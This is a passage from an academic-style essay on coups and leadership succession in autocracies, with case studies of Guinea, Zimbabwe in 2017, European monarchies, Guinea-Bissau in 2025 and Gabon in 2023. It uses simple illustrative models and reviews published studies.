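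The same selection affects the exits of long-serving rulers. In a 2022 study of non-royal autocracies from 1992 to 2019, 31 percent of leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years died in office and 10 percent fell to coups. These are shares of exits, not yearly risks, so they do not show that the risk of a coup falls with time in office.

Insiders who consider fighting over the succession must choose between a safe post and a gamble on the presidency, like the ministers in Francois and colleagues' model. A junior officer has less to lose, so he will accept worse odds. If the presidency is worth 40 and losing leaves a man with nothing, a minister whose post is worth 10 will fight only if his chance of winning is above 10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent. A captain whose place is worth 1 will fight if his chance is above 2.5 percent. The risk of execution would raise both thresholds, but the captain's would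 still be lower.

In Guinea, people with less to lose carried out the coups. Touré had neglected the regular army before the 1984 coup, and the 2008 plotters were mostly officers below the rank of general. Ministers and generals may well have shared an interest in an orderly succession in 2008, since they appeared together on television to support one. Their agreement did not prevent the coup because junior officers had no comparable stake in an orderly succession and could act without the ministers or generals.

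Insiders who want to avoid a fight still have to agree on a candidate. If five ministers all prefer a compromise to a struggle but back different people, they may end up in the struggle anyway. An obvious candidate solves this problem because each minister supports him expecting the others to do the same, which lowers a challenger's chance of winning. A ruling party can provide such a candidate by giving its leaders a place to bargain and a recognised way to choose.

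### Sons as obvious candidates

In a regime without a strong party, the ruler's son may be the obvious successor. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that hereditary succession appeals to a dictator and to powerful people outside his family, who fear a struggle over the leadership. Brownlee tested this argument with data on 258 non-royal autocrats since the Second World War who had held power for at least three years. The test depends on whether the elite already had another way to choose a leader. If a party had existed before the ruler and had brought him to power, its members could use it again to choose his successor. If the ruler had come before the party, its members had no experience of choosing a leader through it and should have been more willing to accept his son.

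Hereditary succession was a realistic possibility in 22 cases:

| | Son took office | Son did not take office |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler came before the party | 5 | 2 |
| Party came before the ruler | 3 | 12 |

Brownlee reports that institutional history accounts for 77 percent of the outcomes, meaning that 17 of the 22 cases (5 + 12) follow the expected pattern. But most of the sons never took office, so always predicting failure would have been right in 14 cases, or 64 percent. Knowing whether the ruler or the party came first therefore adds three correct predictions. If the order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. The evidence favours Tullock, but the sample is small.

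In the cases where the ruler took power before the ruling party existed, every son whom his father groomed took office. Togo fits this pattern, because Eyadéma seized power and later founded the party. Togo also shows how hard it is to tell whether an elite accepts an heir willingly. Tullock argues that elites outside the family prefer the son to a struggle, but they may also support him because the army leaves them no choice.

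Relatives other than sons seem to be a poorer solution. Brownlee notes that Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and that Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983. A brother of about the same age cannot count on outliving the ruler, so he has more reason than a young son to act early.

None of this shows directly that hereditary succession prevents coups, because Brownlee measured whether sons took office, not whether they later faced coup attempts. The comparison also leaves out rulers who fell before a planned succession, such as Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and Saddam Hussein of Iraq, although the plans did not cause their fall.

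### Foreseen and sudden deaths

When insiders can foresee a ruler's death, they can wait for it or act first, as Ben Ali did against Bourguiba. Sharman notes that they may act first if they expect a violent succession. The 79 deaths in office exclude rulers whom insiders overthrew during a final illness, so the count of coups after deaths leaves out some that an approaching death provoked.

Plotters who wait for a president to die may face less resistance, because troops who would have defended the president may not risk their lives for a successor they barely know. But they have to move before that successor takes control. A sudden death leaves both sides unprepared, while a long illness gives the plotters time to organise and the regime time to agree on an heir.

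This can be treated as a race. Suppose the plotters need p days on average to get ready and the regime needs s days to install a successor, and that each side is as likely to finish on one day as on any other. The chance that the plotters finish first is:

s ÷ (p + s)

With invented numbers, the odds depend heavily on whether the regime has an heir ready:

| | Days the plotters need | Days the regime needs | Chance that the plotters finish first |
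|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death, heir agreed | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Sudden death, no heir agreed | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Foreseen death, heir agreed | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Foreseen death, no heir agreed | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The two Guinean coups fit the expectation that armies act faster when a ruler's death is anticipated. Touré died suddenly, and the army took eight days to act. Conté had been ill for a long time, and the officers moved within about half a day of his death. They had probably made some plans in advance, though their failure to agree on a leader suggests that the plans were incomplete. The constitution made Somparé Conté's successor, but he still needed a court declaration and the obedience of the troops in Conakry. In Togo, the army already had a candidate, Faure, and the lawful successor could not reach the capital in time.

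## Zimbabwe 2017: naming a successor, and whether succession rules help

In Guinea in 2008 and Togo in 2005, soldiers ignored the constitutional rules for replacing a president who had died. A succession rule can also matter while the ruler is alive, because it lets every insider know who stands to gain from his departure. Political scientists disagree about whether this protects rulers from coups or endangers them. Zimbabwe offers evidence for both views. In November 2017 President Robert Mugabe, aged 93, dismissed the vice-president who was next in line. The army moved against him about a week later, and he resigned before the end of the month.

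### How Mugabe broke the line of succession

Mugabe had led Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. He became president in 1987 under a constitutional amendment that also created a vice-presidency, and a 1990 amendment added a second. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, describes how Mugabe later kept the succession open by setting two candidates against each other, making one vice-president and keeping the one closer to him out of the post. From 2004 to 2014, Joice Mujuru was vice-president and Emmerson Mnangagwa, a long-standing ally of Mugabe, was her rival. In 2014 Mugabe removed Mujuru, whom he accused of plotting against him, and gave Mnangagwa her post. Mugabe's wife, Grace, then became the rival candidate.

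Each candidate led a faction of the ruling party, ZANU-PF. Lee (2026) writes in an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, that Mnangagwa drew support from veterans of the independence war and from officers he knew from earlier security posts. Grace Mugabe's followers, known as Generation 40, were younger and regularly attacked the veterans. Mnangagwa acted as president whenever Robert Mugabe took his annual holiday, which made him look like the heir. He also used his new position to strengthen his ties with the army.

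Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa on 6 November, apparently to clear the way for Grace, and Mnangagwa fled the country. On 13 November General Constantino Chiwenga, the commander of the defence forces, publicly demanded an end to the purge of party members who had fought for independence. Soldiers seized the state broadcaster and confined Mugabe to his home early on 15 November. Mugabe resigned on 21 November, after his party dropped him as leader and parliament began to impeach him. Mnangagwa returned and became president three days later.

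The dismissal explains the timing of the coup better than anything else. Mugabe was already very old and had been in power for 37 years in October, but the dismissal changed the order of succession. His age probably made that change more alarming, because the next president might take office soon.

The officers had good reason to fear that Grace Mugabe would replace them. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, Goldring and Ward (2025) argue that personalist rulers build a base for their heir from people outside their own inner circle, and that the heir, once in office, uses this base to push the old inner circle aside. Their main evidence comes from North Korea, but Zimbabwe's officers could expect something similar from Generation 40.

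Selectorate theory can express what they stood to lose. Suppose the officers gave Mugabe an even chance of living another three years, and expected Mnangagwa to keep 90 percent of them as president and Grace Mugabe only 10 percent. (These numbers are invented.) While Mnangagwa was next in line, an officer who stayed loyal to Mugabe had this chance of keeping his place:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95 percent

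A coup on Mnangagwa's behalf offered 90 percent at best, so the officer had no reason to take the risk. With Grace Mugabe next in line, loyalty offered much less:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 percent

The coup still offered 90 percent if it succeeded. The officers did not need to think any worse of Mugabe to abandon him.

The soldiers denied that they were staging a coup and left the constitution in force. *Regime cycles and political change in African autocracies*, which covers Zimbabwe, describes a wider shift from military juntas to "constitutional coups" that try to satisfy audiences at home and abroad. The event fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup well because soldiers confined the president before the legal steps were complete, as in Tunisia in 1987.

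### The crown prince problem

The political scientist John Herz described the crown prince problem in 1952, and Ben Ali's takeover in Tunisia was one example. As Sharman explains, an heir who seizes power early will rule for longer and avoids the risk that the ruler will see him growing stronger and replace him.

Some heirs have much more to gain from a coup than others. Let Y be the number of years an heir would rule if he seized power now, W the number he would rule if he waited to inherit, and s the chance that he will still be the heir when the ruler dies. If a failed coup leaves him with nothing, he gains by plotting when the coup's chance of success, p, satisfies:

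p > s × W ÷ Y

In the invented examples below, a king aged 50, his son and his brother all expect to live to 65. The president has two years to live and his deputy has ten.

| Heir | Years of rule after a coup now (Y) | Years of rule if he inherits (W) | Chance of keeping his place (s) | Chance of success that makes a coup worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's son, aged 25 | 40 | 25 | 90% | above 56% |
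| King's brother, aged 45 | 20 | 5 | 90% | above 23% |
| Vice-president of a very old president | 10 | 8 | 90% | above 72% |
| The same man after his dismissal | 10 | 8 | 0% | any |

Gordon Tullock argued for letting the eldest son inherit rather than the king's brother. A brother who waits for the king to die loses most of his own reign, Tullock reasoned, so he will attempt a plot with a lower chance of success than the son would accept.

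The vice-president has even more reason to be patient, because he will not have to wait long. Mugabe died in September 2019, less than two years after the coup. If Mnangagwa had been sure of keeping his post, he would have had little to gain by plotting. His dismissal removed the reward for waiting, so he no longer had the succession to lose by joining a coup, though fear of prison or death might still deter a man in his position.

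### Why a place in the queue might prevent coups

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, argue that succession rules protect dictators because some ambitious insiders gain more by waiting than by plotting. When these insiders wait, others also find it harder to organise a coup. Suppose a coup needs five insiders, who decide independently and would each join with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a succession rule gives two of them a good place in the queue, and this lowers their probability of joining to 30 percent each, the chance drops to 0.8³ × 0.3², or about 5 percent, even though the other three are as willing as before.

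Plotters also risk being exposed by informers. As Lee summarises the argument, an insider who reveals a plot can move up the line of succession, which makes it more dangerous to approach any possible ally.

An heir may even defend the ruler. In a model by Konrad and Mui, which both Sharman and Lee describe, a king can appoint a prince as his successor, and a duke outside the line of succession may try to seize power. The prince is better placed than the duke to overthrow the king, but he helps the king resist the duke to protect his own inheritance. If the duke has a 40 percent chance of defeating the king and then an even chance of defeating the prince, his overall chance of taking the throne drops from 40 to 20 percent. Sharman calls this the barrier effect and counts Zhou's 2023 study of rulers and their successors among the research that presents heirs as a protection.

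The barrier works only if the prince and the duke cannot join forces against the king. Lee objects that Konrad and Mui assume they cannot, and builds a model in which insiders can cooperate with the heir. In that model, naming an heir rarely makes the ruler safer, but it can help if other insiders do not know whether the heir is loyal. A general who would have invited an ambitious minister into a plot may hesitate once the ruler has promoted that minister, because the promotion could mean the minister is close to the ruler.

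Insiders who are not chosen pose a separate danger, because once they know someone else will inherit, a coup may be their only way to power. Sharman uses Mexico to show how rulers can avoid provoking them. From 1934 to 2000 each president chose his successor from the cabinet, but until near the end of his term he made it appear that three or four ministers were in contention. By the time the losers learned the result, the party was already organising around the winner. The system produced eleven peaceful transfers of power.

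Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan went further and groomed no successor. Lee argues that naming an heir from one clan or region could have led other clans or regions to attempt a coup. Niyazov repeatedly purged officials who were building a following, and he stayed in power until his death in 2006. The constitution named the speaker of parliament as acting president, but the speaker's rivals removed him almost at once.

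### Sons and brothers in European monarchies

European monarchies offer a large historical test of succession rules because they used several. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, followed 961 monarchs in 42 states from 1000 to 1800. Some states used primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherited the throne. Others used agnatic seniority, in which it passed to the ruler's eldest brother. In elective monarchies, elites chose the new ruler, usually from the royal family.

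| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share who lost the throne to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell count murders by domestic rivals, forced abdications and deaths in civil war as depositions. They found that monarchs under primogeniture had about a 63 percent lower hazard of deposition than elected monarchs, after adjusting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and changes over time.

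Kings may have needed to be strong already to impose primogeniture. To address this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, relying on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. Compared with election, the hazard was about 66 percent lower under primogeniture and about 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one close to his own age.

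The comparison accounts for permanent differences between states, such as geography, but not for changes around the time of a reform. If a king first broke the power of his nobles and then made his eldest son heir, he and his successors might have been safer even without the new law.

The coding may also favour primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell count a succession law only if a later succession followed the rule and the new monarch kept the throne through his first year. If a king adopted primogeniture and a usurper promptly overthrew him, the law might never enter the data. The same test applies to elective monarchies, but a usurper could satisfy an elective rule by having the nobles choose him.

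Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were four to six times as likely to lose the throne as those succeeded by their sons. This fits Tullock's argument, but part of the difference comes from how the monarchs are grouped. A brother who overthrows the king becomes his successor, so the coup itself puts that king in the group succeeded by brothers. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge the problem and do not treat this result as conclusive.

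Families could also protect a king. In *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives of both sexes reduced the risk of deposition in 27 monarchies. Female relatives protected the monarch from challengers inside and outside the family, while male relatives helped mainly against outsiders. A brother might therefore defend the dynasty against a rebellious duke and still be dangerous himself. Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and found that a steady supply of male heirs reduced palace coups in China, while a shortage of heirs made depositions more likely in Europe.

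Primogeniture also seems to have made successions themselves less violent. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* uses monarchs' natural deaths in 28 states to measure how much a succession raises the risk of civil war. Rivals do not choose when a king dies of natural causes, so such a death is less likely than a deposition to result from existing unrest. Successions substantially increased the risk, but much less in hereditary monarchies. The method deals with the timing of successions and does not explain why some states had adopted primogeniture.

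Primogeniture had drawbacks, which may explain why many states took centuries to adopt it. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that elections and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for war. Kokkonen and Sundell find that foreign enemies initially deposed more monarchs under primogeniture, and that this disadvantage disappeared only after two or three centuries.

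Kokkonen and Sundell also looked at 44 modern monarchs in nine states. Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco had primogeniture, and nobody deposed a ruler there. In every state with the mixture of seniority, appointment and election typical of the Gulf, rivals deposed at least one ruler. However, nine states are too few to separate the effect of the succession rule from that of their other differences.

### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

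Most modern dictators are not monarchs and have no accepted custom of passing power to a son. Frantz and Stein found that dictators with institutional succession rules faced fewer coup attempts.

Frantz and Stein also tried to rule out that safer dictators adopt such rules more often. One of their methods uses an instrument, which is something that affects whether a regime has a succession rule but has no other connection with coups. Suppose, for example, that one colonial power left vice-presidencies behind in its former colonies and another did not. Researchers could estimate the effect of the rule by comparing the two groups of colonies, provided that the colonial powers did not affect later coup risk in any other way. Frantz and Stein report that their result holds under this kind of test. How convincing the test is depends on the assumption that the instrument has no other connection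 with coups, which data alone cannot establish.

The choice of successor may matter as much as having a rule. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a good succession rule must let the old leader leave without a coup and the new one take office without being overthrown. A successor needs a power base to deter rivals, and a vice-president who controls money and appointments has one. Using data on constitutional rules in African autocracies, Meng found that regimes that named the vice-president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions.

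This helps to explain why the rules failed in Guinea in 2008 and Togo in 2005, where the lawful successor had no troops of his own. But the power that would help a vice-president take office after a president dies could also help him overthrow a living one. Meng's result concerns transitions, so it does not by itself show that vice-presidents make coups against sitting rulers less likely.

### Do only secure rulers name successors?

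Lee finds that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023. By contrast, Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports that autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008. The low figure for successors is hard to explain if succession rules make dictators safer, because most dictators should then want them.

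Sharman argues that only a secure ruler can risk naming an heir. The post of successor is a valuable reward, but it benefits only one ally and perhaps his followers, so it does little for a weak ruler who needs support from many people. A weak ruler would also have to give the post to someone powerful enough to be dangerous. A strong ruler who controls the army has less reason to fear that the successor will use the post against him. If so, rulers with successors would face fewer coups even if the successors gave them no protection.

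Meng expects the opposite. A leader who is already safe doesn't need a succession rule, so the rulers who adopt one should be those in danger. If that is right, successors may protect rulers more than a simple comparison suggests, because rulers with successors were more often at risk to begin with.

Sharman tested the two views by asking whether a country is less likely to have a vice-president when its coup risk is high. He first estimated the risk of a successful coup for 2,400 country-years between 1961 and 2006. He used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts country-years by characteristics such as the leader's age, the size of the economy and the presence of a ruling party. Sharman predicted the risk for each country-year using only trees built without it, so that no tree was tested on its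 own training data. A country-year with a coup received a higher estimated risk than one without about 89 percent of the time.

He then compared each country with itself over time. When coup risk rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of having a vice-president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points, depending on which other factors the model included. Only about 20 percent of the country-years had a vice-president, so this is a noticeable change. In the simplest model, the standard error implies that the fall could be anywhere from less than 1 point to almost 8. In that model, coup risk explains only about 1 percent of the variation within countries, so rulers must usually have other reasons for creating or abolishing the post.

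Sharman reads El Salvador as an example of high coup risk discouraging succession rules. Estimated risk there was about 20 percent in 1979, 45 percent in 1980 and 11 percent in 1981. But officers staged a coup in October 1979, and the new junta set aside the old institutions and suspended the vice-presidency until December 1980. The office disappeared because of that coup, not because a ruler who feared one decided against having a deputy. If many of the cases are like this one, the study's findings partly reflect coups removing vice-presidencies.

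Even if Sharman is right about how rulers choose, the bias may be small. Suppose half of all rulers face a 2 percent annual risk of a successful coup, half face 10 percent, and vice-presidents have no effect on either group's risk. The table compares two cases. In the first, which is invented, secure rulers are three times as likely as the others to have a vice-president. The second uses Sharman's estimate, by which an increase in risk of 8 percentage points lowers the chance of having a vice-president by about 3.4 points.

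| | Secure rulers with a vice-president | Endangered rulers with a vice-president | Coup risk with a vice-president | Coup risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | 60% | 20% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Selection at Sharman's estimate | 21.7% | 18.3% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

If selection is strong, vice-presidents appear to cut coup risk by almost half even if they have no effect. If it is as strong as Sharman estimates, the false benefit is less than half a percentage point. The false benefit could still be larger, because he measured changes within countries. Stable countries might be much more likely than unstable ones to have vice-presidents in every year, and a study that compares countries with each other would pick up that difference too.

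Sharman has therefore given a good reason to retest the claim that successors protect rulers, but has not shown that it is false. He did not rerun Frantz and Stein's analysis with his measure of coup risk, and he predicts successful coups while they study attempts. The evidence for monarchies is stronger than that for modern dictatorships, because Kokkonen and Sundell found lower risk under primogeniture even within states that changed their succession rule.

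### What the officers in Zimbabwe were defending

Sharman and Lee disagree about why Mugabe created the vice-presidency. Sharman points out that Mugabe did so at the height of his power. He had just forced ZAPU, the main rival party, into a merger, and the 1987 amendment gave him control over nearly all senior appointments. Lee argues that the long conflict with ZAPU had made Mugabe dependent on his own party's veterans, and that he reassured them by giving the post to one of them, Simon Muzenda. Both motives may have played a part, but Lee also places the appointment after Mugabe had consolidated power, which fits Sharman's account better.

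The crown prince problem explains how Mnangagwa became dangerous but not why the coup came in November 2017. He had the means to stage a coup while he was vice-president, and even ran the country during Mugabe's holidays, yet the army moved only after he had lost the post. He may have been plotting for months, and Mugabe may have suspected this and dismissed him for it. If so, the dismissal brought forward a coup that might have happened anyway.

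Mugabe had also dismissed a vice-president, Mujuru, in 2014, and no coup followed. Her husband, a general, had pressed for her appointment ten years earlier, but he died in 2011. Her removal brought Mnangagwa, whom many officers preferred, closer to the presidency. When Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa in 2017, Mnangagwa had the army's support, and his likely replacement threatened its leaders. The two dismissals suggest that removing a likely successor is most dangerous when it deprives military officers of the future they expected.

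Frantz and Stein's argument fits the years when Mnangagwa could expect to inherit power. He and the officers had more to gain by waiting for the elderly Mugabe to die than by risking a coup. Once Mugabe showed that being next in line guaranteed nothing, they no longer had a reason to wait. The barrier effect disappeared at the same time. In Konrad and Mui's model, the prince defends the king against the duke, but in Zimbabwe the former prince, Mnangagwa, was on the same side as the generals.

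Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* explains both the dismissal and the army's response. Meng argues that a powerful deputy limits a ruler because other insiders can rally around the deputy if the ruler breaks his promises. This threat of removal makes the promises believable. Mugabe's officers had a candidate with experience, contacts and a claim to the presidency, so they did not have to search for a leader as the captains in Guinea did. The threat could deter Mugabe from abandoning the veterans only as long as he believed they would act, and he apparently misjudged them.

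A case like this is hard to record in a yearly dataset. Zimbabwe began 2017 with Mnangagwa as vice-president and had a coup before the year ended. The coup counts against the idea that successors protect rulers if a researcher codes the country as having a successor that year, but in favour of it if the researcher codes the succession as broken from 6 November.

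## Guinea-Bissau 2025: a coup before the election result

On 26 November 2025, soldiers in the West African country of Guinea-Bissau removed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, three days after an election and one day before the electoral commission was due to announce the result. Zimbabwe's officers had turned on President Mugabe after he dismissed the successor they were counting on. An election can put a president's allies in a similar position, because a challenger who wins may replace them.

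### From the vote to the takeover

Embaló took office in February 2020 for the five-year term set by the constitution. The opposition argued that his term had ended on 27 February 2025, while the Supreme Court let him stay until 4 September, as PBS's *Guinea-Bissau soldiers say they have seized power days after national elections* (2025) reported. He had governed without a parliament since December 2023, when he dissolved it after an apparent coup attempt. The authorities had barred his main rival, the former prime minister Domingos Simões Pereira, and Pereira's party, the PAIGC, from the ballot. Pereira asked his supporters to vote for Fernando Dias, a 47-year-old newcomer to politics.

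The vote took place on Sunday 23 November. By Tuesday both Embaló and Dias had claimed victory, according to bne IntelliNews' *Guinea-Bissau soldiers announce seizure of power as post-election tensions deepen*. Around midday on Wednesday people heard gunfire near the presidential palace, and later near the electoral commission's headquarters. Officers calling themselves the High Military Command then announced on state television that they had deposed the president, suspended the electoral process and closed the borders. "I have been deposed," Embaló told France 24. The PAIGC said that soldiers had arrested Pereira and Dias, but Dias told DW (2025) that he had escaped through a back door.

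The next day General Horta Inta-a (also written N'Tam) became transitional president for one year. No official result has appeared. The electoral commission later reported that its vote tally had been destroyed, so nobody can say with confidence who won.

The officers first said they had stopped a plot by Guineans and foreigners to manipulate the result, and they blamed drug traffickers. In early December they instead cited the threat of an ethnic civil war, according to Channels TV's *Guinea Bissau Coup Leader Barred From Running For President, Says Junta* (2025). Both explanations could be true, but the change makes it harder to accept either as the real motive.

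### Did Embaló stage his own overthrow?

Dias called the coup a fabrication meant to keep him from power. Civil society groups and much of the opposition agreed, saying Embaló had arranged it because he was losing. Embaló has always denied this. If his accusers are right, the event was intended as a self-coup, even though it ended with the president in exile.

The men who took over were close to Embaló. Inta-a was his ally, and the new prime minister, Ilídio Vieira Té, had been his finance minister. The general who gave the army's press conference on the day of the coup headed the presidency's military office, according to Al Bawaba's *Guinea-Bissau military seizes power three days after elections, detains president* (2025). These connections raise the suspicion that the coup was staged, but they would also be common in a genuine coup, because officers near a president have the best chance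 of seizing him, as when Hinnawi overthrew Za'im in 1949.

For most of the following year, events seemed to support the opposition's account. The junta published a charter that promised elections within twelve months and barred Inta-a and Vieira Té from standing, which left room for Embaló to return as a candidate. In January 2026 Inta-a set the elections for 6 December. In August voters approved a new constitution that gave the president more power, although the opposition said turnout was very low.

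The junta then turned against Embaló, its supposed patron. When he announced in late September that he would return and run, the authorities refused to let him in. They also began to remove his associates from the army, the government and the civil service, according to a report on allAfrica (2026). Vieira Té had already distanced himself from Embaló and said he was leading a new party.

The break is evidence against a staged coup but does not rule one out, because a president who hands power to a general for a year cannot make him give it back. Suppose an observer first thought a staged coup and a genuine one equally likely, and expected a ban on the president's return after 40 percent of staged coups and 80 percent of genuine ones. Learning of the ban should then lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the coup was staged from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

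On 26 November 2026, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a moved the elections to 26 November 2028. In his decree, he said that the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote were missing. ABC Color's *La junta militar de Guinea-Bisáu aplaza las elecciones generales* (2026) reports that the deadline for registering candidates had passed on 6 October, several parties had not held the congresses they needed, and the electoral commission lacked equipment. The new rules also required presidential candidates to pay a deposit of 50 million CFA francs (about €76,000) and parties to prove they had at least 5,000 members.

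The junta had created some of these obstacles. It restricted party activity until 24 November, two days before the decree, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Still Has No Election Date* (2026), a summary of Portuguese and French news reports. Parties could hardly have organised their congresses under those restrictions. The delay also broke the charter's promise of elections after twelve months, so it resembles a self-coup, though the junta controls the rules it would be breaking.

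### Why act before the result?

Plotters can learn from an election result how much support a president has. If officers expected him to win 70 percent of the vote and he gets 45, they learn that fewer people than they thought are likely to defend him in the streets. Plotters who want this information have reason to wait for the count.

Waiting for the result may be too risky for plotters, because a declared winner is harder to remove. Foreign governments can recognise him, officials know whom to obey, and he can soon replace commanders he distrusts. The soldiers in Bissau acted on 26 November, when two men claimed to have won and a day before an official winner might have been declared.

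The choice between waiting and acting depends on how much the announcement would reduce a coup's chances. Take an official whose post is worth 10 to him if the president stays and 2 if the challenger takes over. A successful coup is worth 8 to him and a failed one nothing. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the president has lost. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Announcement makes a coup harder | Announcement makes no difference |
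|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coup succeeds before the result | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that a coup succeeds after the result | 20% | 70% |
| Value of a coup now | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Value of waiting | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5.6 ≈ 7.4 |
| Better choice | Act now | Wait |

In the first case, an official who waits and learns that the challenger has won will accept the result, because a late coup would be worth only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to him, less than the 2 he gets under the challenger. In the second case, he loses nothing by waiting, because he can still stage the coup after a defeat and may not need one. Fear of losing the election therefore explains a coup before the result only if the plotters also expect a coup to become harder after the announcement or fear being discovered while they wait.

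### What elections do to coup risk

Many coup attempts in dictatorships come after elections. Wig and Rød (2016), in *Cues to Coup Plotters*, argue that the danger arises when an election exposes the ruler's weakness. A poor vote share or a strong opposition reaction suggests that a revolution might succeed, and the ruler's whole circle would lose its privileges in a revolution. Some members of that circle may then remove the ruler, either as a concession to the opposition or to install a harsher government.

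Wig and Rød tested this argument statistically on many cases and found support for it. *Autocratic Elections* (2016), which Wig co-wrote with Knutsen and Nygård, describes the increase in coup risk after a strong opposition performance as substantial. Guinea-Bissau had no official vote share to react to, but Dias's claim of victory was the kind of reaction Wig and Rød mean. Dias had the support of the largest excluded party.

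A winner's vote share is a useful signal of popularity only if votes reflect what people want. Under plurality rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins outright, many voters abandon their favourite for a stronger candidate to keep out someone they dislike. *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019) finds that the winner's share does not predict coup attempts under plurality rules, but that winners with larger shares face fewer attempts under other rules. This difference is good evidence that plotters learn from results. If they used elections only as convenient dates, the winner's share should matter equally under all electoral rules. Popular leaders may be safer for other reasons too, but those reasons should also apply under plurality rules.

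Krishnarajan and Rørbæk (2020), in *The Two-sided Effect of Elections on Coup Attempts*, studied 130 countries that held contested elections between 1952 and 2013. They found that elections during an economic crisis raised the risk of a coup attempt afterwards, while elections during an expansion lowered it. The result held when they accounted for who won and how the economy performed after the vote, so it is not simply due to governments losing more elections in bad times.

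Krishnarajan's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, summarises an earlier version of the study with 128 countries. That version measured the economy by average growth over two years and compared each country with itself at other times. In democracies, elections during an economic crisis seem to lead to coups through protests, which officers take as a sign that the public would accept a takeover. In autocracies, the link is repression, because a ruler who expects to do badly cracks down before the vote and so depends more on soldiers, who may prefer removing him to shooting at crowds.

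Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose the normal risk of a coup attempt is 4 percent a year, and an election raises it to 7 percent in a crisis and lowers it to 2 percent in an expansion. If 40 percent of elections take place in a crisis, the average risk after an election is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 percent. A study that ignored the economy would find no effect of elections.

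Krishnarajan also reports that the effects are strongest immediately after an election and last two or three years. That pattern fits lasting anger at a government better than an attempt to act before the result is announced, so it helps explain why a country might be at risk after a vote, but not why soldiers would act on a particular day.

The main evidence for shorter periods comes from monthly forecasts. Powell and Besaw's *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État* uses CoupCast, which estimates every country's coup risk each month. Estimated risk was higher when an election was approaching and in the month of the vote. This was true in both democracies and autocracies, but the increase was larger in autocracies. Estimated risk also rose significantly for six months after an incumbent lost. These are a model's estimates, not counts of actual coups. In July 2018,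 when Zimbabwe voted for the first time since Mugabe's removal, the model ranked it as the country most likely to have a coup, but none occurred.

Powell and Besaw also point out a gap in studies that look only at elections that took place. In March 2012 soldiers in Mali overthrew the government a month before a scheduled election, which the coup then cancelled. A dataset of completed elections omits that election, so a study using it could not count the coup as linked to an election. A study of vote shares would similarly have to leave out Guinea-Bissau, where people voted but there was no result. Such studies miss the coups that most successfully prevent a result, and probably understate the risk of a coup before a result is announced.

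### Gabon 2023: a coup after the result

In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had survived a coup attempt in 2019 while recovering from a stroke. The country voted on 26 August 2023, and in the early hours of 30 August the election authority declared that he had won another term with about 64 percent of the vote. Soon afterwards, officers appeared on television, annulled the election and dissolved the main state institutions. They made General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the Republican Guard, transitional president.

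Fear of electoral defeat cannot explain the 2023 coup in Gabon, because Bongo's allies had just won another term by the official count. Respect for the voters is not a convincing motive either. The officers said the election had not been credible, but they did not recount the votes or offer the presidency to the opposition candidate, Albert Ondo Ossa, who had accused the government of fraud.

The announcement may have made the coup easier. A declared victory protects a president only if people believe it. If many Gabonese thought that Bongo had stolen the election, officers could expect crowds to welcome his removal. They would have had less public support a day earlier, when Bongo might still have conceded or claimed a narrower win. Wig and Rød's argument could also apply, since removing Bongo was a way to prevent an uprising that might have ousted the Republican Guard's commanders along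 with him.

| | Guinea-Bissau 2025 | Gabon 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the vote to the coup | 3 days | 4 days |
| Official result | None | Victory for the incumbent |
| Officers' complaint about the election | A plot to manipulate the result | The election was not credible |
| Who took power | A general close to the president | The commander of the Republican Guard |
| What happened to the vote | Officers suspended the process | Officers annulled it |

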